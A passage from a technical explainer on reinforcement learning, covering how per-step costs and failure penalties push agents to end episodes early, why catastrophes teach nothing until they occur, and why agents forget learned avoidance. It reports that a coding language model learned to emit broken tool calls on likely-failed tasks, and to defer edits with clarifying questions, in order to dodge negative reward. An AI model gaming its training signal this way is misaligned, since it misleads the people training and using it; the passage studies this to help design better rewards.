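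r_end > r + γV(s′)

Here r_end is the total reward the agent receives on the last step, including any penalty. The right-hand side is the value of the best action that continues the episode.

Suppose the delivery robot starts an episode at the top of the stairs and has not yet found its destination. As far as it has learned, it will receive −1 on each of the 50 remaining steps, for a return of −50. Stepping off the stairs immediately gives −1 for the step minus the penalty P, so stepping off is better whenever P is below 49. With only 10 steps left, it is better only if P is below 9, so the incentive to end the episode shrinks as fewer steps remain.

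This robot underestimates the return it could get, since the long route would return 5. But even a robot that knew every route might jump. A delivery that takes L steps returns 20 − L, and jumping with a penalty of P returns −1 − P, so jumping is the best policy when L is more than 21 + P. Without a penalty, jumping is best for every destination more than 21 steps away. A penalty above 29 would stop a skilled robot from jumping on any trip that fits into 50 steps, but an untrained robot needs a penalty of at least 49.

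Without a time limit, the discount factor determines how much the agent expects to lose by continuing. A reward of −1 per step forever adds up to a discounted return of −100 at γ = 0.99. If the failure penalty replaces the last step's ordinary reward, any penalty below 100 gives the agent a higher return for failing immediately than for continuing. If the penalty is added to that reward, the threshold is 99. At γ = 0.999, these thresholds rise to 1,000 and 999.

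The distance to the stairs doesn't affect the robot's choice, so it would cross the whole building to fall down them. A step towards the stairs carries the same penalty as a step anywhere else. By the time the robot arrives, discounting has shrunk the penalty for falling and the endless step penalties by the same factor.

### How the step cost creates the incentive

Designers often give an agent a small negative reward at each step to stop it from standing still. If that reward is −c, a robot that waits through a 50-step episode receives −50c. A robot that ends the episode by jumping down the stairs on the first step receives −c − P, where P is the penalty for jumping, so jumping beats waiting when P is below 49c. Without the per-step negative reward, any positive penalty makes jumping worse than waiting.

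The step cost can also leave an untrained robot with no good reason to explore. The untrained robot from the discussion of timid agents delivers on 2% of its trips, falls on 20% and runs out of time on the rest. If the trips that end early take 25 steps on average and the step cost is 1, its expected returns are as follows.

| Penalty | Exploring | Waiting | Jumping at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −46.1 | −50 | −11 |
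| 40 | −52.1 | −50 | −41 |
| 60 | −56.1 | −50 | −61 |

The robot's best choice is to jump if the penalty is below 49 and to wait if it is above 49. Exploring is never the best choice at any penalty unless the step cost is below about 0.09. At a step cost of 0.05, for example, exploring is best if the penalty is between about 2.2 and 3.4. That range is narrow, so a designer who doesn't know the robot's success rate in advance would find it hard to choose a penalty within it.

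### Death and the universal agent

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to reason about what very capable agents would do.

The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent estimates a 10% chance of dying on this step. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of zero.

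Their two main theorems concern a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The proof is short. Death is worth zero, so it is worse than a future with a positive value and better than one with a negative value. (They leave out situations where every action is worth zero, since the agent then has nothing to decide.)

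Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best because, as in the earlier examples, the value of death stays at zero while all other values shift. Here that zero is a by-product of the mathematics rather than a deliberate choice.

The theorems don't carry over directly to an agent that has to learn its environment, because it never observes its own death. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it puts more weight on a version of the world without that risk, and its estimate of the danger on the path it follows tends to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to the case with a known environment, because the environment resets after each episode and the learner can learn from experience that ending an episode stops the losses.

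Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that preferred to end itself would do so once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would still be dangerous and would need a relatively safe way to end itself. The delivery robot's quickest way to end an episode, for example, is to throw itself down a staircase.

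### Imitation learners whose rewards have one sign

Termination-seeking is easy to observe in imitation learning, where the designer doesn't write the reward. In the adversarial form of the method, one network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner then receives a reward that increases with D. Researchers commonly use one of three formulas:

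- −log(1 − D), which is always positive
- log D, which is always negative
- log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative when it is below

All three formulas rank actions in the same order, but most programs assign a value of zero to the state after an episode ends, so the sign of the reward determines whether the agent tries to survive or to finish early. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the sign alone by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so that the positive formula gave the same reward on every step and contained no information about the expert. A simulated hopper trained on this reward still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score.

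The same formula fails when the task is to finish quickly. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. With their reward values and γ = 0.99, this direct path gives a return of about 0.77. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing gets about 1.06, even though the backward step earns nothing. In a test with a simulated robot arm, an agent trained with this reward failed completely to copy the expert, even with 600 demonstrations.

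A reward formula that allows both positive and negative rewards doesn't fully solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert, so nearly all the rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly end their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

The bias can differ between programs that implement the same algorithm. *DERAIL* compared three implementations of GAIL, a standard adversarial method, in tests where the agent can either move between two states for 10 steps or leave early. Two implementations matched the expert when every reward was +1 and did worse than random when every reward was −1, while the third did the reverse.

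Another algorithm in *DERAIL* learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, and its results ranged from random to expert level. The program compared only pieces of the same length, which always had the same total reward, so it learned nothing from them. Each run kept the reward it started with, and the sign of that reward was set by chance.

### Do neutral rewards solve the problem?

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, argue for the formula that allows both signs, which they call neutral. They first work out when an always-positive reward makes an agent stall. Suppose each expert-like action earns R and any other action earns nothing. On the last step, the agent can finish and earn R, or it can alternate between wrong and right actions forever, which is worth γR/(1 − γ²). Stalling is worth more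 than finishing if γ is above about 0.618, and almost 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

If the agent instead loses R for each wrong action, it no longer gains by alternating or by ending the episode with a wrong action. This argument assumes a perfect discriminator, which a learner doesn't have early in training.

Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in gridworlds, some of which had more than one way to end an episode. In one, the agent faced four doors and had to open the red one, but opening any door ended the episode. In another, it had to reach a goal without touching lava. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts.

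| Reward | Reach a goal in an empty room | Open the red door | Reach a goal past lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Always negative and the same for every action | 100% | 38% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The third row is the clearest evidence of termination-seeking. That agent had learned nothing from the expert, yet it always reached the goal in the empty room, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. When there were four doors, it went to the nearest one, which during training was the red door about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance.

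Kostrikov and colleagues' learned absorbing reward did poorly on the door task. Jena and colleagues think this is because every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so if the expert's endings make that state valuable, opening the wrong door becomes valuable too. They tested their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the original might do better. On the same task, the neutral reward led the always-negative one by only about two attempts in 60.

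Neutral rewards did much worse in a later comparison. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested eight reward formulas on simulated robots, with scores scaled so that the expert gets 1. With one standard algorithm, the neutral reward scored about 0.01 on the four-legged ant and zero on the hopper and a two-legged walker. The always-positive reward scored above 1 on all three. Wang concludes that the bias towards ending early is much more common than the bias towards surviving.

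That conclusion probably depends on the choice of tasks. The always-negative reward worked well on only two of Wang's six robots, a running cheetah and a reaching arm, whose episodes always run to the time limit. The other four can end their episodes by falling, so an always-positive reward suits them. In Jena and colleagues' gridworlds, where success ends the episode, the always-positive reward almost never worked.

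Making the rewards positive isn't enough, either. One of Wang's reward formulas gave between 1 and about 2.7 points per step, and the ant learned nothing useful. Wang suspects the guaranteed point is the problem, because the ant earns it even for actions quite unlike the expert's.

### A robot that learned to overload its motors

Kobayashi found that negative rewards ruined learning on the two-pole task, and observed the same failure on a physical robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. The robot had to swing as widely as possible with all its joints moving together. The reward was negative at every step, though less so for better swings, and the episode ended as a failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere.

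In every version of the experiment, the robot at first learned to swing so hard that its motors drew too much current. When the learner used the standard value of zero after an episode ended, the robot then learned to fail as fast as possible. When the learner ignored the ending and used its ordinary estimate of the next state's value, the robot kept failing because the reward didn't depend on the current, so the learner had no signal that drawing too much was bad. The robot learned to swing within the limit only with Kobayashi's method, which deliberately undervalues endings. Kobayashi ran three trials of each version.

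### Language models that stop early

A language model that works in steps often decides when to stop, so it can also escape a bad score by ending early. Cursor found such a case in Composer, a coding model it trains on users' reactions to its work. To read a file or run a command, Composer must emit a correctly formatted request, known as a tool call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

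The remedy was to count broken calls as negative examples. The model also found a less obvious escape. Because part of the reward depended on its edits, it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions. When monitoring showed that the model was making far fewer edits, Jackson and colleagues changed the reward. This escape is harder to penalise than a broken tool call because asking a question is often the right thing to do.

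Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the reward for stopping changes behaviour. Their model draws an image, inspects it, and then either edits it or declares it finished, with at most three edits. The model lost 0.5 points for declaring a wrong image finished. In a second version, it also received a bonus for stopping at a correct image and lost 0.5 points for editing one.

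According to the paper, these changes lowered the confidence at which stopping breaks even from 100% to 50%. Accuracy fell from 82% to 79%. Of the second model's 116 failures, 112 were wrong images that it had declared finished, often with edits still available. Both training runs used the same starting model and random seed, so the rewards are the likely cause, although a three-point difference on a single seed leaves some doubt.

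Fan and colleagues kept only the penalty, but a model that should stop only when it is certain may continue too long. In one of their failure cases, the first image correctly showed four giraffes. The model counted three, used all its edits to add another, and finished with the wrong number.

Limits on length can create the same incentive. In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a small model to steer a larger one through a problem within a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces. They point out that a penalty for exceeding the budget creates a "perverse incentive" to stop before solving the problem, so their reward also penalises a wrong answer that leaves part of the budget unused.

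Suppose the budget is 1,000 tokens. With the paper's settings, a wrong answer scores −0.4 after 200 tokens, zero after exactly 1,000, and −0.25 after 1,500. On a question it can't answer correctly, the model therefore scores best by using exactly its full budget. This seems an acceptable drawback. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, training with this reward raised one model's accuracy from 56.7% to 60.0% and slightly reduced the number of tokens it used.

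### Repairs and their side effects

The table shows how the main repairs affect the delivery robot's return for four kinds of behaviour. The baseline has a penalty of 10 and a reward of −1 per step.

| Reward | Jump at once | Wait 50 steps | Deliver in 15 steps | Deliver on step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | −11 | −50 | 5 | −30 |
| Penalty raised to 60 | −61 | −50 | 5 | −30 |
| 1.5 points added to every step | −9.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 45 |
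| Remaining step costs charged at a fall | −60 | −50 | 5 | −30 |

Raising the penalty makes waiting better than jumping. But as shown earlier, an agent early in training that still falls on a fifth of its trips then does better to wait than to attempt the trip.

Adding a large enough constant to each step's reward makes continuing better for the agent than ending the episode, so termination becomes a deterrent again. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, relies on the same effect. Its ordinary rewards are positive, and a character that falls gets zero for the rest of the episode. Ending the episode at a fall also keeps examples of characters struggling on the ground from dominating the training data.

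For a task that ends in success, the same constant can make the agent stall. With 1.5 points added, the robot gains half a point per step and earns the most by delivering at the last possible moment. Without a time limit, at γ = 0.99, it would never make a delivery worth 20 points if it gained more than about 0.2 points per step. This trade-off appeared in Kobayashi's tests, where positive rewards suited the two-pole task but worsened results for a robot arm that has to reach a target. With the standard value of zero after an ending, one algorithm averaged −6.3 on the arm task with negative rewards and −15.2 with positive ones.

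Deducting the points for all remaining steps when the robot falls avoids this problem. If the robot falls on its first step, it loses 1 point for that step, 49 for the steps it would have taken, and the fall penalty. This is equivalent to an absorbing state in which the robot keeps losing 1 point per step until time runs out. A successful delivery still stops the deductions, so faster deliveries still score higher. Any positive fall penalty now makes jumping worse than waiting, and exploring is the beginner's best choice as long as the penalty is below 4.5. The designer can raise the penalty as the robot improves.

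This repair slightly changes the risk that the robot accepts. A fall on step 5 of the short route now subtracts an extra 45 points, so the robot switches to the long route at a penalty of 935 instead of 980. The extra deduction also depends on the time left. If the robot can't observe the time, the deduction for the same fall appears to vary from 0 to 49 points, which makes the robot's value estimates noisier. With discounting and no time limit, the deduction is a constant 99 points at γ = 0.99.

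The designer must also apply the penalty only to failures. If the absorbing state gave the same reward after every ending, either the agent would have no reason to finish quickly or, as with the coloured doors, a wrong ending would be as good as a right one.

Some designers of language-model agents get a similar result by penalising steps only when the agent succeeds. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a model to plan how to make a molecule from available ingredients. A complete plan scores 1, minus up to 0.3 for too many calls to a chemistry model and up to 0.3 for too long a chain of reactions. Any failure scores −1, or −1.5 if the agent never makes a valid tool call, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early. *SAAS* (2026), which trains models to search for information only when they need it, likewise penalises unnecessary searches only if the answer is fully correct, partly to avoid discouraging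 searches before the model has learned to use them.

Without the cap on deductions in *RetroAgent*, a slow success could score less than a failure, and the agent would again have an incentive to fail. The drawback of this design is that an agent that is going to fail anyway has no incentive to finish quickly.

Kobayashi's fix changes the learner instead of the reward. When an episode ends, the learner's target is the usual r + γV(s′) minus a correction that is never negative. The correction shrinks towards zero when the values have settled, as they would for an arm resting at its target, so that the learner doesn't undervalue a stable success too much. It doesn't always shrink enough. With negative rewards, one algorithm averaged −11.4 on the reaching task with the correction and −8.6 with the standard method, which sets the value after an ending to zero. On a pole-balancing task with rewards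 only for success, another algorithm averaged 66 with the correction and 135 when it ignored endings, though results varied widely between runs. Kobayashi attributes both shortfalls to too much exploration. The correction also depends on the learner's current estimates, so a designer can't convert it into a fixed penalty or work out how much risk it allows.

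## Why the penalty teaches nothing until a catastrophe has happened

At the start of training, the delivery robot's value estimates don't include the penalty, so the robot can't weigh a fall against a faster delivery. The penalty is a number in the environment's code, and it enters an update only when the robot falls and receives it as a reward.

### No fall, no update

Suppose a designer trains three copies of the robot from the same random seed, one with no penalty for falling, one with a penalty of 1,000 and one with a penalty of a million. Until the first fall, all three take the same actions, receive the same rewards and make the same updates.

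This applies to any learner that has no model and so learns only from the steps it has taken. A learner with a model can also apply the penalty to falls it predicts. Thomas and colleagues note that algorithms without a model typically can't use an engineer's knowledge of the failure states and have to commit some violations first. *Trial without Error* (2017) concludes that ordinary agents can't learn a task with zero catastrophes, because they avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it.

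One fall may not be enough, either. If the robot keeps a separate estimate for each state, a fall at one staircase doesn't change the estimates for the others, so the robot has to fall down each of them at least once. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) accepts that agents must experience any catastrophic action that the designers didn't foresee, but aims to make one experience enough. Its method records the state and action in a database and checks every later policy against it, including those of other agents. A fleet of robots could share the database, but one of them would still have to fall before the others could avoid the same fall.

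### How long the first catastrophe takes

If each episode has a probability p of catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1−p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one, this has to shrink to 0.05, which takes

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p) ≈ 3/p

episodes. The last column of the table assumes that the robot makes 100 trips a day.

| Risk per trip | Average trips up to the first fall | Trips for a 95% chance of a fall | Time |
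|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| One in a million | 1 million | About 3 million | 82 years |

A thousand robots that pooled their experience would cut the 82 years to a month, but they would fall just as often per trip.

At a risk of one in a million, the exchange-rate rule requires a penalty of about 10 million to make the robot choose the long route. Even with that penalty, the robot would use the stairs for a million trips, on average, before the penalty had any effect.

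By the same formula, a designer who sees 300 trips without a fall can rule out, with 95% confidence, only fall risks above about 1% per trip.

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) estimate that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would average one fatality per 100 million miles. It would have to drive about 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one. Some commentators want self-driving cars to be up to 100 times safer than people, which would raise the average to as much as 10 billion miles per fatality.

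### Better behaviour makes the lessons rarer

The risk p depends on the agent's policy, so it shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose an untrained robot falls on 20% of its trips, and it learns enough from each fall to halve the risk. The first fall takes 5 trips on average, the next takes another 10, and the one after that another 20. After ten falls and about 5,000 trips, the risk is one in 5,000. Ten more falls reduce the risk to one in 5 million, but take about 5.2 million more trips.

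Each halving of the fall rate requires one fall, however safe the robot already is, and takes twice as long as the previous halving. This estimate is probably optimistic, because later falls are likely to have more unusual causes, and learning from one may do little to prevent the next.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same obstacle for deep learning in general. As a system gets safer, dangerous events make up a smaller share of its data, and the useful signal gets lost in the data from ordinary driving. The few dangerous events also make the gradient estimates very noisy. One of their suggestions is to train mainly on dangerous events. In the 2022 version, they add that crashes alone are not enough and that the data should include near misses.

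Near misses are much more common than crashes, but if the penalty is the learner's only information about danger, it can't learn about danger from them until it has crashed once. When the robot wobbles at the top of the stairs and then arrives safely, it earns its usual 19 points for the last step. Until it has fallen once, a trip with a wobble counts in favour of the short route. A designer can change this by penalising the wobble, as Hao did for the robot arm that passed too close to a pillar, but then has to know in advance what a near miss looks like.

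### Harm during training and harm after deployment

A designer should count catastrophes during training separately from those after deployment, even though the reward may be the same for both. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues tested two learners on an island exercise. Both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The training produced a successful final policy, but the same training with real robots would have destroyed more than 100 of them.

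The main attraction of simulation is that harm during training isn't real. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with a penalty of 1 for each collision. Training ran for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. That much experience would fill more than 200 million nine-second trips, so even a catastrophe that occurs once in a million trips would happen about 200 times.

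A physical robot can also learn from real falls if they do little damage, for example in a padded room. In medicine, there is often no comparably safe way to learn from mistakes. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study programs that recommend insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes. They point out that ethical constraints rule out retraining on patients by trial and error, so they use simulated patients.

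Simulation helps only with dangers that the simulator includes. If the designer left out wet floors, the simulated robot never slips on one, so training won't lower the value it assigns to walking across one. Even if the simulator includes a danger, the agent may not recognise it in a new place.

### Lava in a new place

Leike and colleagues tested this in an environment called lava world, described in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017). The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and touching the lava brings a negative reward and ends the episode. The agent trains on a single layout for a million steps and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower.

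The two learners, Rainbow and A2C, were among the best available in 2017. They learned to avoid the lava in training, but in the test they averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The averages don't give the rate of catastrophes, because an agent that spends 100 steps against a wall, at −1 per step, scores −100 without touching any lava.

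A larger penalty would probably not have helped. The lava was in the same place in every training episode, so an agent that had memorised a path scored as well as one that looked for the lava. The penalty marked certain squares as bad, but nothing in the training data showed whether they were bad because of their position or because of the lava in them.

Training on many layouts removes this ambiguity. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) measured how many are needed. Each gridworld was 5 by 5 cells, with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for entering the lava and got nothing if it reached neither within 50 steps. The researchers trained DQN agents on varying numbers of these worlds until their performance stopped improving, then tested them on new ones.

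More training worlds generally helped, but even after 1,000 of them the standard agent still walked into lava in some new worlds, despite performing well in training. Kenton and colleagues reduced the failures by averaging nine separately trained networks, or by adding a classifier that blocked actions it classified as dangerous. But the classifier seems to have blocked too many actions. With more than 100 training worlds, the agent using it reached the goal less often than the standard agent.

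Neither averaging nor related methods helped much in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues, who trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, suspect that the delay between jumping towards the lava and touching it made the danger harder to learn about. Once the agent has jumped, it can't change course in mid-air to avoid the lava. The reward may have contributed too. It took away 5 points for either touching lava or running out of time, so an agent that couldn't reach the coin had little reason to prefer running out of time.

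Both studies are early results from very small worlds, and both used agents that later systems have long since overtaken.

### Later results from driving simulators

Researchers have since run similar tests in driving simulators, with far more training, and most found that variety helps. In *MetaDrive* (2021), crashes and rule violations on unseen roads fell sharply as the number of training scenes grew. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) trained on up to 100,000 recorded traffic scenes and found no significant gap in performance between familiar and new scenes once there were at least 10,000 training scenes. In *Driver Dojo* (2022), however, agents generally did better on 2,000 unseen scenarios after training on 100 scenarios than on 10,000. If both groups trained for equally long, the agents with 10,000 scenarios had much less practice on each one, which may explain the difference.

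In a 2026 study, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained cars by self-play, in which one policy drives every car in the scene, and then tested one car at a time among recordings of human traffic. Cars trained on 10 scenes collided in 25.2% of the tests, and cars trained on 50,000 scenes collided in 2%. The car could not have avoided some of the collisions in that 2%, because recorded vehicles don't brake for it.

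On average, ten times as many scenes roughly halved the collision rate. At that pace, getting from 2% to 0.02% would take about 200 billion scenes. The pace may well change, but variety alone looks like an inefficient way to eliminate the last failures.

The number of scenes also doesn't show what varies between them. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained cars by self-play for 100 billion steps. The cars caused almost no collisions among copies of the policy they had trained with, but about ten times as many among cars that followed a simple rule-based driving model, and further training brought no steady improvement. A more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

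These cars had paid a penalty for collisions throughout their training, but they had learned to avoid colliding with drivers like themselves. The 3/p rule therefore seems to apply separately to each kind of danger that the learner doesn't recognise as similar to an earlier one, so a million crashes with one sort of driver may not count as even one crash with another. Distelzweig and colleagues report that an earlier system, GigaFlow, generalised much better because it gave its simulated drivers randomly varied rewards, which produced a range of driving styles. GigaFlow needed 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

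Replacing the penalty with an explicit constraint doesn't solve the problem. Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe-learning algorithms on simulated patients of three age groups with three types of diabetes and treatment. Policies that met their safety constraints on the training patients often violated them on new ones. The patients differed in ways the program could not observe directly, such as how strongly they responded to insulin.

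### Starting with caution instead

People are careful near a staircase even if they have never fallen down one. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, which suggests that they start with a lot of relevant knowledge. One way to give a learner something similar is to start it with pessimistic values, so that any action it hasn't tried looks bad.

For the robot with no step cost, waiting is worth 0. If the designer sets the starting value of every other action to −1,000, the robot never moves, so it never falls. It also never delivers a parcel or learns that the corridor is safe. Making it try random actions would correct the values for the corridor, but those actions would also lead it to the stairs, and it would start falling again.

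The designer could instead lower only the values near the stairs. This works, but the designer has to know where the stairs are, and could then simply block the robot's access to them. Lowering the values everywhere doesn't require knowing where the stairs are, but it rules out useful actions along with dangerous ones.

A neural network may also lose its low starting estimates before they are needed. In the simple network described earlier, any change to the corridor's estimate changes the estimate for the top of the stairs by 90% as much. Suppose both start at −1,000 and the robot learns from repeated visits that the corridor is worth 15. That 1,015-point correction also raises the estimate for the stairs by about 914, to about −86, although the robot has never been there. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) describes the same weakness in high starting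 values, which are meant to make untried actions look good so that the agent explores. It warns that a network may lose these values before the agent reaches a new state. Low starting values should be equally fragile.

Some methods renew the pessimism throughout training. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) caps the estimated values of states that don't resemble those in an expert's demonstrations. In four simulated tasks, this led to fewer violations than methods that try to infer the constraints explicitly, but it reduced reward in tasks that required a lot of contact with objects. Where the demonstrations are sparse, the agent may be too cautious or not cautious enough.

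Relying on knowledge of how the environment works has a similar drawback. Thomas and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid failure if the true next state is always among those its model predicts as possible. But in situations very unlike those the agent has seen, the model may have to include so many possible next states that no action looks safe enough for the guarantee to apply.

The agent can also ask a mentor for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts on its own in states close to those it has already asked about, and asks for help in all others. This requires a competent mentor who is available before the agent makes the mistake.

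Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with formal performance guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and essentially rely on trying everything. They show that if some mistakes are irreparable, any algorithm in their general setting either constantly asks a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods, how often the algorithm asks and how much less safe it is than the mentor can both shrink towards zero over time.

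## Why agents return to catastrophes they had learned to avoid

An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe can forget what it learned and cause the catastrophe again. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this happens in a deep Q-network (DQN). Once the agent has failed often enough to learn a safe policy, it stops failing, so the network trains almost entirely on safe states. Its estimates for the dangerous states then drift because nothing in the data corrects them, and eventually the agent tries a dangerous action and fails again. They call this the "Sisyphean curse", after the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever.

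### Why a network forgets and a table doesn't

In a table of values, no update touches the entry for the top of the stairs while the robot stays away, so it stays where the last fall left it. In a neural network, as explained earlier, updates at other states change it too. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, work out the approximate size of this side effect. In simplified form:

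change at state x ≈ step size × error at state x′ × overlap of x and x′

Here x′ is the state the learner is training on. The overlap is the dot product of the network's gradients at the two states, which measures how much the estimates at those states depend on the same weights. In a table, the overlap between different states is zero. In the simple network described earlier, the top of the stairs and the corridor have an overlap of 0.9, so when the corridor's estimate rises as the robot gets better at its job, the estimate at the stairs rises almost as much, even though the stairs are as dangerous as before.

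The same overlap lets a network apply what it learned from one fall to many similar staircases, so a designer wouldn't want to remove it entirely. Lan and colleagues aim for an overlap near zero only between dissimilar states. They built networks whose units respond to a narrow range of inputs, and their agents learned better, especially with little stored experience. This method would help less at the top of the stairs, which looks much like the corridor.

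*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports some forgetting in every kind of deep learning tested, including a DQN. It measures forgetting by how much a learner's predictions change when the learner trains on data drawn from those same predictions. Such data contain nothing new. By this measure, a learner that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule never forgets. The neural networks that learned fastest forgot a moderate amount.

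### Why a larger penalty doesn't stop the cycle

The penalty's size doesn't affect an update whose data contain no failures, just as it didn't before the first catastrophe. A larger penalty initially lowers the estimate further, so the drift takes longer to undo that, but the delay may be short.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned to take the long route, and each trip without a fall reduces the loss it expects at the stairs by 1%. It returns to the stairs once that loss drops below 9.8 points. With a penalty of 2,000 and a 1% risk, the expected loss starts at 20 points and takes about 71 trips to drop that far. With a penalty of 200,000, it takes about 529 trips. The robot then takes the stairs for an average of 100 trips before falling. If one fall fully restores the estimate, the robot falls about once in 171 trips with the smaller penalty and once in 629 with the larger, so making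 the penalty 100 times as large reduces the frequency of falls by a factor of less than four.

*Trial without Error* reports an experiment in which an agent playing *Pong* was penalized for moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which counted as a catastrophe. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best score any agent achieved, yet the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers counted how many times per episode a trained agent attempted catastrophic actions, which a separate program blocked.

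| | Agent picks actions at random from its policy | Agent always picks the most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning continues | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning stopped | 0.003 | 0 |

Random action choices can't be the main cause, because removing them while learning continued raised the catastrophe rate. The rate fell only when learning stopped. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

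A designer can prevent further forgetting by freezing the policy before using it. The frozen policy can't adapt to anything new, and the designer has to check that it hadn't already forgotten how to avoid a catastrophe when it was frozen.

### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, *Adventure Seeker*, to demonstrate the cycle. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move takes the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the player's position. If the player goes past either end, it falls and the episode ends.

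The reward rises all the way to the edge, so a player can't tell from it that a fall is near. A player that walks right from the middle collects about 37 points before falling after about 50 steps. A player that stops at 0.9 has about 28 points when it gets there, but it passes the first player's total after 11 more steps and can keep collecting points. The best policy is simply to go left above some position and right below it.

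The DQN quickly learned a nearly optimal policy of this kind, but with further training it alternated between that policy and one that always moved right. Every network soon settled at a constant rate of falls.

In Cart-Pole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns 1 point per step. The episode ends if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but here too the DQN settled at a constant failure rate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) also reports that Cart-Pole agents with too small a store of past experience never became stable. Making the agents keep exploring, which should keep failures in the data, didn't produce good, stable performance either.

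Neither environment has an explicit penalty. The early ending is the only deterrent, and its effect on the estimates fades in the same way.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to recognise danger. It works as follows:

1. When the agent fails, the program puts the last few states before the failure into a store of danger states, and the earlier states of that episode into a store of safe states. The number of steps that count as dangerous is the fear radius.
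2. After every step, the second network, called the danger model, trains on a batch drawn half from each store. It learns to classify whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within the fear radius.
3. The program subtracts λ × d(s′) from the DQN's usual target, where d(s′) is the danger model's output for the next state, between 0 and 1, and λ is a constant called the fear factor.
4. The fear factor rises steadily from zero to its full value early in training, while the danger model is still learning.

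Danger states make up half of each training batch for the danger model, even when failures have become rare. The fear penalty also applies as soon as the agent gets close to a danger, so the agent can relearn to avoid it without failing again.

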